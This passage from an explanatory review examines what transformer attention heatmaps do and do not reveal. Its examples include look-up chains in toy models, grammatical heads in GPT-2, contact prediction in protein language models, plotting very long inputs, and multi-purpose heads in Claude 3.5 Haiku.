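The last "Ann" attends to "Bea" in the first three layers and to "Cal" in the fourth. It never attends to "Eve", so no map in the model has a dark cell linking the two ends of the chain. Blocking the direct link from the last "Ann" to "Eve" in every layer wouldn't change the answer, but replacing "Eve" with another name in the text would. A method that combines layers, such as attention rollout, could trace the path in this example.

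A model could also follow the chain one step per layer. The last "Ann" would attend to "Bea", "Cal", "Dana" and "Eve" in turn, and the final map would show the far link. This takes five layers instead of four. Whether a heatmap shows the dependency therefore depends on which method the model has learned.

### What trained models do with chains

Sanford and colleagues trained models on a mixture of chains of up to 16 look-ups, in sequences of 100 tokens. Models with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 layers handled chains of up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 look-ups with small errors, as the formula predicts. In the four-layer model, the attention maps closely matched the method above, with one-step links in layers 2 and 3 and two-step links in layer 4. On chains of 16 look-ups, the same model got 61 percent of the tokens wrong, and the maps in its deeper layers had no clear pattern. The researchers compared the maps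 with the expected links but did not ablate the heads.

Muşat tested his circuits by intervention. He trained three models with 12 layers and one head per layer on chains of three look-ups. Then he replaced the attention map of each head that seemed idle with a trivial map, and that of each useful head with a fixed map pointing only to the expected token. The error stayed below 0.05. Removing almost any of the remaining links raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89.

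All three models used four heads, although three would have been enough. In each, the first useful head connected the two tokens of a pair, but the rest of the circuit differed between models. A 24-layer model trained on chains of four look-ups used layers 14, 21, 22, 23 and 24. You would learn little from any one of its attention maps, and most of them are unrelated to the task.

As with multiplication, the models needed help with the intermediate steps. When the training targets included only the final token of a three-step chain, none of Muşat's models learned it, whether they had one layer or eight. When the targets included every token in the chain, the models learned the first look-up, then the second, and so on. Sanford and colleagues' mixture of short and long chains probably helped in a similar way.

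Large language models seem to get enough of this kind of help from ordinary text. Muşat gave several of them questions such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", mixed with other chains so that guessing wouldn't work. Without special training, they were almost perfect on chains of up to five look-ups. This shows that they can follow chains, but doesn't identify the attention heads involved.

Ma and Sojoudi (November 2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied how depth affects searching a network of links with branches and dead ends. They proved that a transformer with $k \geq 3$ layers can look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps when choosing where to go next, which is 3 steps with 4 layers and 129 with 10. As in the chain of bosses, each extra layer combines two stretches that earlier layers have already worked out.

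### Multi-step paths in English sentences

Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, looked for heads whose strongest attention connects words more than one grammatical link apart in ordinary English. In "He sat on the chair", standard grammatical annotation links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on", so "sat" and "on" are two steps apart.

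In GPT-2 XL, the best head for two-step pairs, such as "sat" and "on", found 71 percent of them, and the best head for one-step pairs, such as "sat" and "chair", found 41 percent. Nearly half of the two-step pairs are adjacent words, which a head that always attends to the previous word would get right. Excluding these pairs lowered the two-step score to 57 percent, still well above the one-step score.

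Then they took the top 10 percent of heads for each kind of pair and flattened their attention by keeping each head's weight on the first token, which is usually a sink, and spreading the rest evenly over the other earlier tokens. They tested GPT-2 XL on BLiMP, where the model has to pick the grammatical sentence out of two, and on LAMBADA, where it has to predict the last word of a passage from the wider context. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

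| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for one-step pairs | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Best for two-step pairs | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both groups | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All of these losses were larger than those from flattening the same number of random heads. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B mostly followed the same pattern, though in Llama the difference from random heads was smaller on LAMBADA.

The study shows that these heads matter, but it is weak evidence for relays. GPT-2 XL is a causal model, so it processes "on" without access to "chair", and a link from "on" to "sat" can't have passed through "chair". "On" and "sat" are two steps apart in the grammar but only one in the attention map, so a heatmap shows the link directly.

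Distance is also a problem, because Sashida and colleagues found that the two-step pairs are typically closer together than the one-step pairs, which may be why heads find them more easily. Flattening 120 heads that attend to nearby words probably disrupts much more than grammar, and the loss on LAMBADA was about five times as large as the loss on the grammar test.

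## Protein models checked against folded structures

In bracket strings and multiplication, the rules determine what each token depends on, but the inputs are artificial. Proteins are natural sequences for which something close to a correct answer is known. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape, bringing together amino acids that are far apart in the chain. Laboratories have measured the shapes of many proteins, so researchers can check a model's attention maps against the pairs of amino acids that touch.

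### Contacts and how to score them

Researchers usually count two amino acids as in contact if they are within 8 ångströms (0.8 billionths of a metre) of each other in the folded protein. The contact is long-range if the two amino acids are at least 24 positions apart in the chain.

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, without any measured structures. Most of the models in this section are bidirectional and train by filling in hidden amino acids. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together in evolution, because when one changes, the protein may keep its shape only if the other changes too. Each therefore helps the model predict the other. Contacts and dependencies don't match perfectly, since some touching pairs probably constrain each other very little.

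The usual score is the precision over the top $L/2$ pairs, where $L$ is the number of amino acids. You rank all pairs at least 24 positions apart by how strongly the method links them, then compute the share of the top $L/2$ that are real contacts. A protein with 100 amino acids has 2,926 such pairs, so the score uses the top 50. If 30 of them are contacts, the precision is 0.60. If 88 of the 2,926 pairs are contacts, picking at random would give about 0.03. The score depends only on the ranking, so a head with tiny weights can score well, and contacts ranked outside the top 50 don't lower the score.

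### Heads that link touching amino acids

In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) ran five protein models on 5,000 sequences and looked only at attention weights above 0.3. For each head, they computed the share of these weights that linked amino acids in contact. They counted contacts between amino acids at least 6 positions apart, rather than requiring 24, and excluded attention to special tokens, which are attention sinks in BERT.

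In the best head of ProtBert-BFD, a model with 420 million parameters, 63.2 percent of the strong attention weights linked amino acids that are in contact in the folded protein, while only 1.3 percent of all pairs in the data are contacts. The best heads in the other four models reached between 44.5 and 58.5 percent. The heads that matched contacts best were in the deepest layers.

The 1.3 percent is the right baseline for a head that attends at random, but it is too low for a head that prefers certain distances, because contacts are more common at some distances than at others. The same problem came up with grammar in GPT-2, where a head that attends to the previous word matched grammatical links best. Vig and colleagues also compared the models with versions in which they shuffled the weights in each row, but shuffling also destroys any distance preference, so the comparison doesn't test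 whether one explains the result. Still, a distance preference alone is unlikely to produce 63 percent. The 63 percent also doesn't measure how many contacts the head misses, and Vig and colleagues describe their analysis as purely associative.

### Average product correction

Attention sinks and other heavily attended positions can push the wrong pairs to the top of the ranking. Protein researchers had a similar problem before transformers, when they looked for contacts by comparing related proteins. Some positions scored high with almost every other position, for reasons such as shared ancestry. Their solution, from 2008, was average product correction (APC). Later in 2020, Rao, Meier and colleagues, in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, applied it to attention maps:

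$$F^{\text{APC}}_{ij} = F_{ij} - \frac{F_i\,F_j}{F}$$

$F_{ij}$ is the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, $F_i$ is the sum of row $i$, $F_j$ is the sum of column $j$, and $F$ is the sum of the whole map. The fraction is the value you would expect if the cell were dark only because its row and column are dark overall.

Here is a made-up map of four tokens in which every token attends strongly to token 1. The corrected values are in brackets.

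| Attending token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 0.7 (0.1) | 0.1 (0) | 0.1 (0) | 0.1 (−0.1) |
| Token 2 | 0.4 (−0.2) | 0.1 (0) | 0.1 (0) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Token 3 | 0.7 (0.1) | 0.1 (0) | 0.1 (0) | 0.1 (−0.1) |
| Token 4 | 0.6 (0) | 0.1 (0) | 0.1 (0) | 0.2 (0) |

The first column sums to 2.4, the last to 0.8, and the whole map to 4. The highest raw weights are the two 0.7s in the first column, which the correction reduces to 0.7 − (1 × 2.4)/4 = 0.1. The link from token 2 to token 4 becomes 0.4 − (1 × 0.8)/4 = 0.2, which is now the highest value.

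Each row of a raw map sums to 1, so APC only subtracts each column's average. Before applying APC, Rao and colleagues averaged each map with its mirror image, because a contact has no direction. The rows then have different sums, so the correction depends on both row and column sums.

APC needs only the attention map, whereas weighting by vector length also needs the value vectors. But APC treats attention from everywhere as background, so if all the other tokens really did depend on token 1, it would remove those links. Unlike Oskin's lift, it also doesn't correct for distance.

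### Choosing heads with labelled proteins

Rao and colleagues studied ESM-1b, a model with 650 million parameters and 660 heads (33 layers of 20). They corrected all 660 maps and fitted a logistic regression that combines each head's value for a pair of positions into a probability of contact. They used 20 proteins with known structures and a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful heads to zero, which left only 102 heads with a nonzero weight. The table shows the long-range precision over the top $L/2$ pairs for 14,842 other proteins.

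| Method | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| Best single head | 0.381 |
| Average of the ten heads with the largest regression weights | 0.494 |
| Regression fitted on one protein | 0.506 |
| Regression fitted on Gremlin's predictions for 20 proteins | 0.513 |
| Regression fitted on 20 measured structures | 0.533 |
| Gremlin, with its best input data | 0.522 |

Gremlin is an established tool that fits a separate statistical model to each family of related proteins. Given only the sequences that ESM-1b trained on, it had a precision of 0.431.

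Most likely, the language model learned the contacts and the regression only found the attention heads that show them. The regression has just 661 adjustable numbers, and its input is the attention between amino acids, not the amino acids themselves. One labelled protein was nearly enough to fit it, although the result depended a lot on which protein was used. The precision also rose steadily as the language model trained and got better at filling in hidden amino acids.

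The regression also shows why a dark cell means different things in different heads. One head had a large positive weight for contacts 3 to 5 positions apart and a large negative weight for long-range ones, so a dark cell far from the diagonal in that head's map is, if anything, evidence against a contact.

To test how much the model relies on fixed positions, Rao and colleagues inserted runs of one amino acid, alanine, into 1,000 proteins. On average, the precision of its contact predictions fell only when they inserted more than 64 alanines in the middle of the chain or more than 256 at either end. An insertion in the middle moves the two halves apart in the sequence, so heads that always attended a fixed number of places away would have lost the contacts between them.

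Some of the predicted contacts that were counted as errors were real. For one protein, the model predicted contacts around positions 215 and 415 that don't occur within a single chain. Two copies of this protein join together, and the predicted contacts are between the copies. Measured structures can leave out real dependencies, so precision may understate how well the attention maps capture them.

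### Comparing the maps with a perturbation test

The studies so far compare maps with the fold, but not with what the model's output depends on. You can measure that by changing one amino acid and recording how the predictions at every other position change. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, turned this into a method called the categorical Jacobian:

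$$J[i,a,j,b] = \text{score}_{i \to a}[j,b] - \text{score}[j,b]$$

The first term is the model's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$ after position $i$ is changed to amino acid $a$, and the second is the same score for the original protein. Each pair of positions therefore has a 20-by-20 table of changes in score. The method takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes for each pair, then applies APC to the resulting map. For a protein of 300 amino acids, this takes 19 × 300 = 5,700 runs on altered sequences and one on the original, while an attention map takes one run.

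Contacts predicted from the categorical Jacobian of a 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model had an average precision of 0.80 on 1,431 proteins. A statistical model fitted to related proteins reached 0.67. The model's own contact head, a regression trained on ESM-2's attention maps, reached 0.87. Zhang and colleagues counted amino acids up to 10 ångströms apart as contacts, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Rao and colleagues.

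Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, ran a stricter comparison on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, which also has 660 heads. To exclude proteins whose close relatives the model might have trained on, he started with 553 structures released since September 2022 and removed every protein with a similar sequence in a large current database. Of the 56 left, 39 were long enough. He ranked the heads by their precision on ten labelled proteins from this set, averaged the corrected maps of the top ten heads, and used the other 29 proteins for testing.

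| Method | 29 unfamiliar proteins | 200 familiar proteins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of ten heads | 0.459 | 0.762 |
| Best single head | 0.396 | 0.678 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0.369 | 0.733 |

On the unfamiliar proteins, the ten heads did significantly better than the categorical Jacobian, while the single head and the Jacobian did not differ significantly. The ten heads also did better in three other bidirectional models, but Thorstenson tested those models on the same 29 proteins, so the results add less evidence than three new experiments would.

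The score measures agreement with the fold, so it doesn't show whether attention maps are better than the perturbation method at identifying what the model's output depends on. A model's prediction can respond to an amino acid that doesn't touch the predicted one. The perturbation method tests this dependence more directly, so it is encouraging for attention maps that the two methods mostly pick the same pairs. The shared pairs make up about 59 percent of all the pairs that either method picks, so roughly three quarters of each method's picks are also in the other's.

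There is good evidence that the model's output depends on distant amino acids, but only correlational evidence that it does so through the contact heads. Neither Rao and colleagues nor Thorstenson switched off those heads to see if the model became worse at filling in hidden amino acids.

### Averaging, correcting and selecting

Thorstenson repeated his tests without APC to see how much it contributes.

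| Heads and test proteins | Raw maps | With APC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One head, unfamiliar | 0.3975 | 0.3960 |
| Ten heads, unfamiliar | 0.4632 | 0.4590 |
| One head, familiar | 0.6755 | 0.6783 |
| Ten heads, familiar | 0.7624 | 0.7621 |

APC changes precision by less than half a percentage point and makes the results slightly worse on the unfamiliar proteins. Averaging ten heads instead of using one adds 6 to 9 points. Thorstenson suggests that APC has little effect because the late layers of these models have already lost most of the background pattern it removes. Head selection may also explain this, because a head whose map is mostly vertical stripes would rank contacts badly and wouldn't make the top ten.

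Averaging works only with the right heads. The average of all 660 corrected maps had a precision of 0.163 on the unfamiliar proteins. Averaging only the maps from the last 30 percent of the layers, where most contact heads are, raised it to 0.303, still far below the 0.459 of the ten selected heads. Selecting heads with ten labeled proteins gave almost exactly the same ten as selecting with 50, and even three proteins gave mostly the same ones.

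A regression fitted on 50 proteins scored 0.457, about the same as the plain average of ten heads. Thorstenson writes that Rao and colleagues had already found a plain average to be better than their regression, but in Rao and colleagues' results the regression scored higher, at 0.533 against 0.494 for the average.

How much averaging helps depends on how contact information is spread across a model's heads. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the head that was best overall was best for only 45 percent of individual proteins, so other heads add information. In the smallest ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, one head was best for 69 percent of proteins, and averaging ten heads lowered precision on familiar proteins from 0.249 to 0.211. A heatmap of the best head can therefore show most of what one model has learned about contacts but miss much of what another has learned.

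### Familiar proteins and causal models

All three methods scored 28 to 36 points lower on unfamiliar proteins than on familiar ones. Memorized sequences probably explain some of this drop, but the unfamiliar proteins may also be harder, so Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on the effect of memorization. A comparison of model sizes also suggests memorization, since the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 beat the 650-million-parameter version by 2.8 points on familiar proteins but by only 0.4 points on unfamiliar ones.

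The signal almost vanished in two causal protein models, ProGen2-xlarge and ProGen2-large. On familiar proteins, the best head in ProGen2-xlarge reached a precision of 0.193, compared with 0.678 in ESM-2, and averaging ten heads gave 0.112. ProGen2-large scored close to zero. A version of the perturbation test adapted to causal models also failed, so the problem isn't limited to attention maps.

Causal attention could be the reason, since a token can't attend to a contact that comes later in the chain. But the two ProGen2 models also differ from the others in training data and architecture, and Thorstenson doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. The scoring may also lower the precision of causal models even when they use the contacts. A causal model predicts the amino acid at position $i$ from the vector at position $i - 1$, so attention that helps predict position $i$ from its contact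 $j$ would appear one row before the scored cell. This probably doesn't explain the whole collapse.

### Renaming the amino acids

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested how the models find contacts by consistently renaming the 20 amino acids, so that every alanine might become a lysine and every lysine a tryptophan. Renaming a whole family of related proteins this way doesn't change which positions vary together. The established statistical methods rely on exactly this information, and Batra and Keluskar proved that these methods' predictions stay the same.

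The language models failed the test. The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 predicted contacts for nine proteins before and after renaming, measured with the categorical Jacobian on pairs at least 12 positions apart. Only 1.5 percent of the top $L/2$ pairs stayed the same, which is about what chance would give. When amino acids were swapped only within groups of chemically similar ones, such as lysine and arginine, 65.5 percent stayed the same.

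They repeated the test with ESM-2's contact head, which makes the result relevant to attention maps. For contacts at least 24 positions apart, the overlap was 0.025 after random renaming and 0.774 after swaps within groups. The number of changes doesn't explain the difference. In cytochrome c, swaps within groups changed 76 of 104 positions and left an overlap of 0.699, while random substitutions at the same positions left 0.013. However, swaps within groups didn't always preserve the predictions. In protein G, a small protein, the overlap fell to 0.071.

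The result undermines the explanation that these models detect contacts by working out which positions vary together, whatever the amino acids are. That was never very plausible for ESM-2, because its input is a single protein, with no information about how the family varies. It has to recognize the sequence and use what it learned in training, and renaming the amino acids makes the sequence unrecognizable. The stronger evidence comes from MSA Transformer, which takes a whole family of aligned proteins as input. Its overlap after random renaming was 0.147, well above chance but far below the statistical methods' perfect score.

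An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this account. They hid all of a protein from ESM-2 except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded structure, then gradually revealed more on the outer side of each. When the segments were more than 100 positions apart, the contact head recovered half of the contacts once about 30 amino acids were revealed on each side. In one protein, the predicted contact between two segments 196 positions apart was missing with 13 revealed on each side and fully present with 14. ESM-2 seems to recognize two local patterns that it has learned usually touch. This is still a long-range dependency, but it is specific to particular patterns and doesn't require the amino acids in between.

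The finding that some heads link touching amino acids in natural proteins rests on measured structures, so the renaming test doesn't undermine it. The test also supports the idea that these links depend on content. Renaming leaves every position and distance unchanged, so heads that attended to fixed distances should have kept much of their pattern.

A simpler objection to the test is that the models had never encountered renamed proteins and may fail on any strange input. Batra and Keluskar point out that the model's measure of how unlikely a sequence is stopped rising after they had renamed six amino acids, while the overlap kept falling. But a measure that has reached its limit can't show whether the sequences are still getting stranger. They acknowledge that a model trained on renamed sequences might pass.

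### How much of this applies to text

Thorstenson chose heads using ten labelled proteins, and those heads worked on new proteins because a contact is the same kind of relation in every protein. Long-range dependencies in text are more varied, and no measured structure lists them all. Heads chosen for one kind can miss another, as Gema and colleagues found with literal and indirect questions.

Averaging all the heads requires no labels, but in proteins it gave about a third of the precision of the ten selected heads. Oskin's 16 reader heads in Mistral-7B had a similar advantage over the whole model. Averaging only the last layers helped in proteins but might not in text, since Oskin's reader heads were mostly in the middle layers.

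Imperfect labels are a more promising option. When Rao and colleagues fitted their regression on Gremlin's predictions instead of measured structures, precision fell only from 0.533 to 0.513. For text, the labels could be scores obtained by shortening the context, as Cífka and Liutkus did. You could then choose the heads that attend to the highest-scoring distant tokens and test them on other texts. This would select heads that match the dependencies the model uses, which may not include all those in the text.

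The corrections don't transfer directly either. Averaging a map with its mirror image makes sense for contacts, which have no direction, but a pronoun's dependence on a name does have one. In a causal map, the first token's column has a weight in every row and the last token's column has only one, so the column sums in APC would partly reflect position. The correction would be largest for the earliest tokens, including any that matter.

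Most current language models are causal, so the collapse in ProGen2 is a reason for caution. But the collapse can't be a general property of causal attention, because the retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues found in causal text models attend to the right distant words.

The distances are also much shorter than in long documents. Among the familiar proteins, 19 percent of the true contacts were more than 128 positions apart and only 3 percent were more than 256 apart. ESM-2 can't process more than 1,024 amino acids at once. The protein results are therefore good evidence that selected attention heads can track real dependencies over tens to a few hundred tokens, but they don't show whether heads can do so over the thousands of tokens between a novel's first and last chapters.

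## Reading heatmaps of long inputs and of heads with several jobs

A map of a 300-token protein has 90,000 cells, so a screen can show every one. For a 32,768-token text, the length that Wu and colleagues used for LongAttn, each head's map has about 1.07 billion cells. A plot of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels merges about 1,074 of them into each pixel, a block of roughly 33 by 33 tokens. If one token gives half its attention to a single distant word and the other weights in the block are near zero, the pixel's average is about 0.0005 and the heatmap looks blank there.

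### Averages, maxima and colour scales

Averaging weakens some patterns much more than others. Here are the pixel values for some invented patterns in a map of that size:

| Pattern in the map | Average in the pixel | Maximum in the pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One far weight of 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Every token gives 0.6 to the first token | 0.018 | 0.6 |
| Every token gives 0.9 to the token before it | 0.027 | 0.9 |
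| Even attention, halfway through the text | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |

Attention sinks and near attention stay visible after averaging because they fill a cell in each of the 33 rows, while the far link fills one cell in total. An averaged heatmap of a long text therefore tends to look local even if the head has strong long-range links.

The colour scale also affects whether the far link is visible. On a linear scale from 0 to the largest average in the table, the far link gets about 2 percent of the full colour. On a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 0.1, it gets 42 percent, the previous-token diagonal gets 86 percent and evenly spread attention gets 20 percent. This makes the far link visible, but a nearly 60-fold difference in weight now looks like a twofold difference in shade. Evenly spread attention, which does not depend on the text's content, also appears light grey.

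*LongMamba* (2025) uses logarithmic maps of Mamba models, which aren't transformers, at 2,000 and 16,000 tokens and outlines every value above 0.001. In a transformer, a fixed cut-off gets stricter as the text grows, because attention spread evenly over the text would give each token half the cut-off at 2,000 tokens and a sixteenth of it at 16,000.

Taking the maximum of each block keeps a far link at full strength, but a block with one strong cell looks the same as a block with 33. The maximum is better for finding a far link, and the average is better for judging how much weight goes to a region. On a linear scale, even the maximum wouldn't make the planted sentences in Oskin's tests visible, because their cells averaged about 0.003 before any merging.

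### One head or the mean of all heads

Averaging over heads dilutes a link in the same way. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so a weight of 0.5 in one head adds only about 0.0005 to the mean, even at full resolution.

The mean does contain some information. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) weighted attention by vector length and averaged it over all attending tokens and all heads, which gives a profile with one number for each token of the text. They computed these profiles for 67 models and 850 documents and removed the effect of position. On average, a model's profile had a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, and 0.02 with the consensus on a different document. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the profile also had a correlation of 0.635 with a gradient-based measure of how much each token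 influences the output.

But the profile has no rows, so it can't show how far away the attending tokens are. A name that matters to one sentence 20,000 tokens later could get the same value as a word that all its neighbours attend to slightly. Influence profiles from Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention, agree with it about as well as a transformer's do. The profile is therefore better evidence about which words matter in a text than about how attention links them.

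When Maiorca and colleagues instead computed each head's share of the total, the result was specific to the model. Profiles from two halves of the documents correlated at 0.99 within a model, compared with 0.37 between models of different architectures.

### Drawing only part of the map

If you know which row matters, you can plot only that row. *HISA* (2026) plots the attention of the first output token in DeepSeek-V3.2, with input positions on one axis and layers on the other. For 32,768 tokens and 60 layers, that takes about 2 million cells, which is almost manageable. The high weights tended to form continuous stretches, such as a block of code, that persisted over several layers. But this plot leaves out the row for the name in the question, which is where the model found the right passage in Oskin's tests.

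*Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) splits a 12,000-token input into 46 chunks and adds up the attention in each. When weights are summed along a row, a weight of 0.5 on a distant word still adds 0.5 to its chunk, whereas averaging would reduce it to about 0.002. But the heatmap no longer shows which word received the attention, since each chunk has about 260 tokens. The paper shows layer 24 because the effect of its training method was clearest there, so you can't judge from the heatmap how typical the effect is.

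When the evidence is labelled, one number per head may be enough. *AttnComp* (2025) plots how much attention each head gives to the sentences people marked as evidence for a question about a long article. Certain middle-layer heads in Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B attended selectively to these sentences. Their position is consistent with that of Oskin's reader heads.

All of these displays need somebody to choose the row, layer or sentences. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, tried to find the important regions automatically, and without storing the whole map. At 100,000 tokens, one map takes 20 gigabytes. They put the total for Gemma 3 4B at 3.84 terabytes, although 34 layers of eight heads at 20 gigabytes each would come to 5.4. Their method works as follows:

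1. Divide the text into blocks of, say, 32 tokens.
2. For each block of attending tokens, split the earlier text into $k$ stretches. Halve every stretch, score the halves, keep the best $k$, and repeat until only single blocks remain. The score is the largest dot product between a query in the attending block and a key in the first block of the stretch.
3. Run the model with only the surviving links, and look for the smallest $k$ at which it still writes the same next two tokens.

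The method removed 97 to 99 percent of the links in reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. In texts of up to 20,000 tokens with planted facts, it removed 90 to 96 percent, and the link to the fact remained clearly visible. The output check makes this stronger evidence than a heatmap, but a check on two tokens is a weak test, and Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims.

The search could easily miss an isolated far token, because it evaluates a long stretch by its first block. The continuous stretches in *HISA* suggest that this shortcut is often safe, but it could fail on a single name in an unrelated paragraph. Every row also keeps the same number of blocks, although later rows have more to choose from, so pruning is heaviest in the rows with the longest links. In texts longer than 8,000 tokens, heavier pruning made the model fail to retrieve facts planted near the end.

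In one 1,000-token test, the model retrieved the fact with six blocks kept per row but not with three. Rosser and colleagues subtracted one set of links from the other, and the remaining links ran from the fact to the output along two routes, one through a pair of blocks in the middle of the text and the other through the last few blocks. That looks like a relay, though they didn't block either route to check.

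Plotting a shorter text in place of a long one is risky. *DAM* (2025) shows a head in Llama 3.2 3B with a clear band of attention to nearby tokens when the input is 32 or 64 tokens long, but the band fades by 256. In a causal model, later text can't change earlier rows, so if the longer input extends the shorter one, the first rows must still contain the band. It fades either because later tokens attend differently or because the larger plot draws it too thin to see.

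You can also change the model so that its maps have fewer cells to draw. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes training methods that penalize every active attention link. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applied such a penalty to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. Only about 0.4 percent of the attention links stayed active, and accuracy on two planted-fact tests was close to that of a model with ordinary attention (0.919 and 0.922, against 0.918 and 0.925). If the active links are spread evenly, each token still has about 16 per head. The maps also show the attention of the retrained model, which may retrieve facts differently from the original. The paper calls interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

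### Many texts instead of one heatmap

Even a perfect heatmap shows only one head on one text. To see more, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, plotted the queries and keys from 200 sentences as points in a scatterplot, one plot per head. Heads that attend to the next token formed spirals. One of the researchers they interviewed doubted the method because reducing 64 dimensions to two or three distorts distances, and asked how to know whether to trust the plots.

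HeadVis (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool from the AI company Anthropic, starts with a scatterplot of heads, placed by statistics such as layer or induction score. Clicking on a head shows passages from a large collection of text, with each token coloured by the largest weight it gives to any other token. Hovering over a token shows where it attends. You can also view the tokens that attend or receive attention most strongly on average.

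Colouring by the maximum makes one strong long-range link visible however long the passage is, but it hides attention that a head spreads over many tokens. Anthropic's published *headvis* code skips the first position when it computes these maxima, which removes both the usual attention sink and any real use of the first token. It samples passages from ten bands of activation, from weakest to strongest. This improves on Vig and Belinkov's GPT-2 examples, which came from a search for the sentences with the strongest attention.

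Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version of HeadVis with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. Looking at each head for a minute would take more than 600 hours, so in practice people use statistics to choose which heads to view. Some statistics miss relevant heads. The induction score, for example, counts only literal repeats, so it misses a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. This head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training an image model on the maps to find recurring patterns, which would depend less on choosing statistics in advance.

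### A head with three jobs

Claude 3.5 Haiku can keep to a line length, for example in an old email where every line breaks before 60 characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how it does this and found heads that measure the width of earlier lines. When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text, they found that it does three things:

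- From a line break, it attends to the previous line break. This is how it measures the line.
- From the second part of a year, it attends to the first. The model reads 1776 as "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- From the end of a long word, it attends to the beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

If one head both tracks line widths and joins up dates, a heatmap of a wrapped email would show only the first job, and a heatmap of a history book only the second. Labelling the head by either job alone would lead to mistakes. If you called it a line-width head, switched it off and found that the model got worse at history, you might wrongly conclude that line lengths matter for history. The head's average attention distance would also be misleading. At about four characters per token, a 60-character line is about 15 tokens long, while the parts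 of a year are adjacent. If half of the head's attention went to each, the average distance would be 8 tokens, which matches neither job.

To check whether these were separate jobs, Luger and colleagues took the head's queries, keys and outputs for its strongest links and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. The jobs formed separate clusters in all three plots. The team treats this as a hint, since the plots leave out most dimensions. A stronger test, which they haven't done, would split the head into three and show that the three heads together reproduce the original.

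Even someone who knew all three of the head's jobs could get the details wrong. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and nothing in the maps suggested an exception. When Luger and colleagues put different years into a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

Other models also have heads with several jobs. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes one that continues sequences, such as "Second" after "First", and also completes acronyms. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads in Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and EuroLLM that help with several unrelated translation problems.

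Several heads can also share one job. Haiku estimates how many characters are left on a line with at least three heads that respond at different distances from the limit. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so you couldn't tell the two apart from its map alone. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found broader evidence in an 18-layer model. They trained substitutes for an attention layer, each built from many small units. When each unit could use only one head's map, the substitute needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. Luger and colleagues still know of no confirmed case in a large language model where a behaviour can't be read from any single head and becomes clear only when you combine heads.

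### When the reason is not in the word

Another head in Haiku attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The two words have no obvious connection. The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit.

Luger and colleagues suspected that the head links places that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as being in one country when one of them was in another. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In the passage about the trip, replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

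The word "a" mattered because an earlier head had attended from it to "Chikumbuso" and written information about Zambia into the vector for "a". That information affected where the later head attended. So the dark cell joins "Ivory" and "a", although the relation is between Ivory Coast and a nonprofit mentioned earlier. This is an example of the mixing that Pascual and colleagues measured in BERT.

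### Explaining an attention score through features

Luger and colleagues used a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2025) to find out what was in the vector at "a". The method first splits each token's residual vector into features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that becomes active for a recognizable kind of content, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. A separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, finds these directions and measures how strongly each is active.

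Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual vectors, so you can replace each vector in the score before the softmax with its sum of features and multiply out:

$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k \;\approx\; \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(u_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j\right)$$

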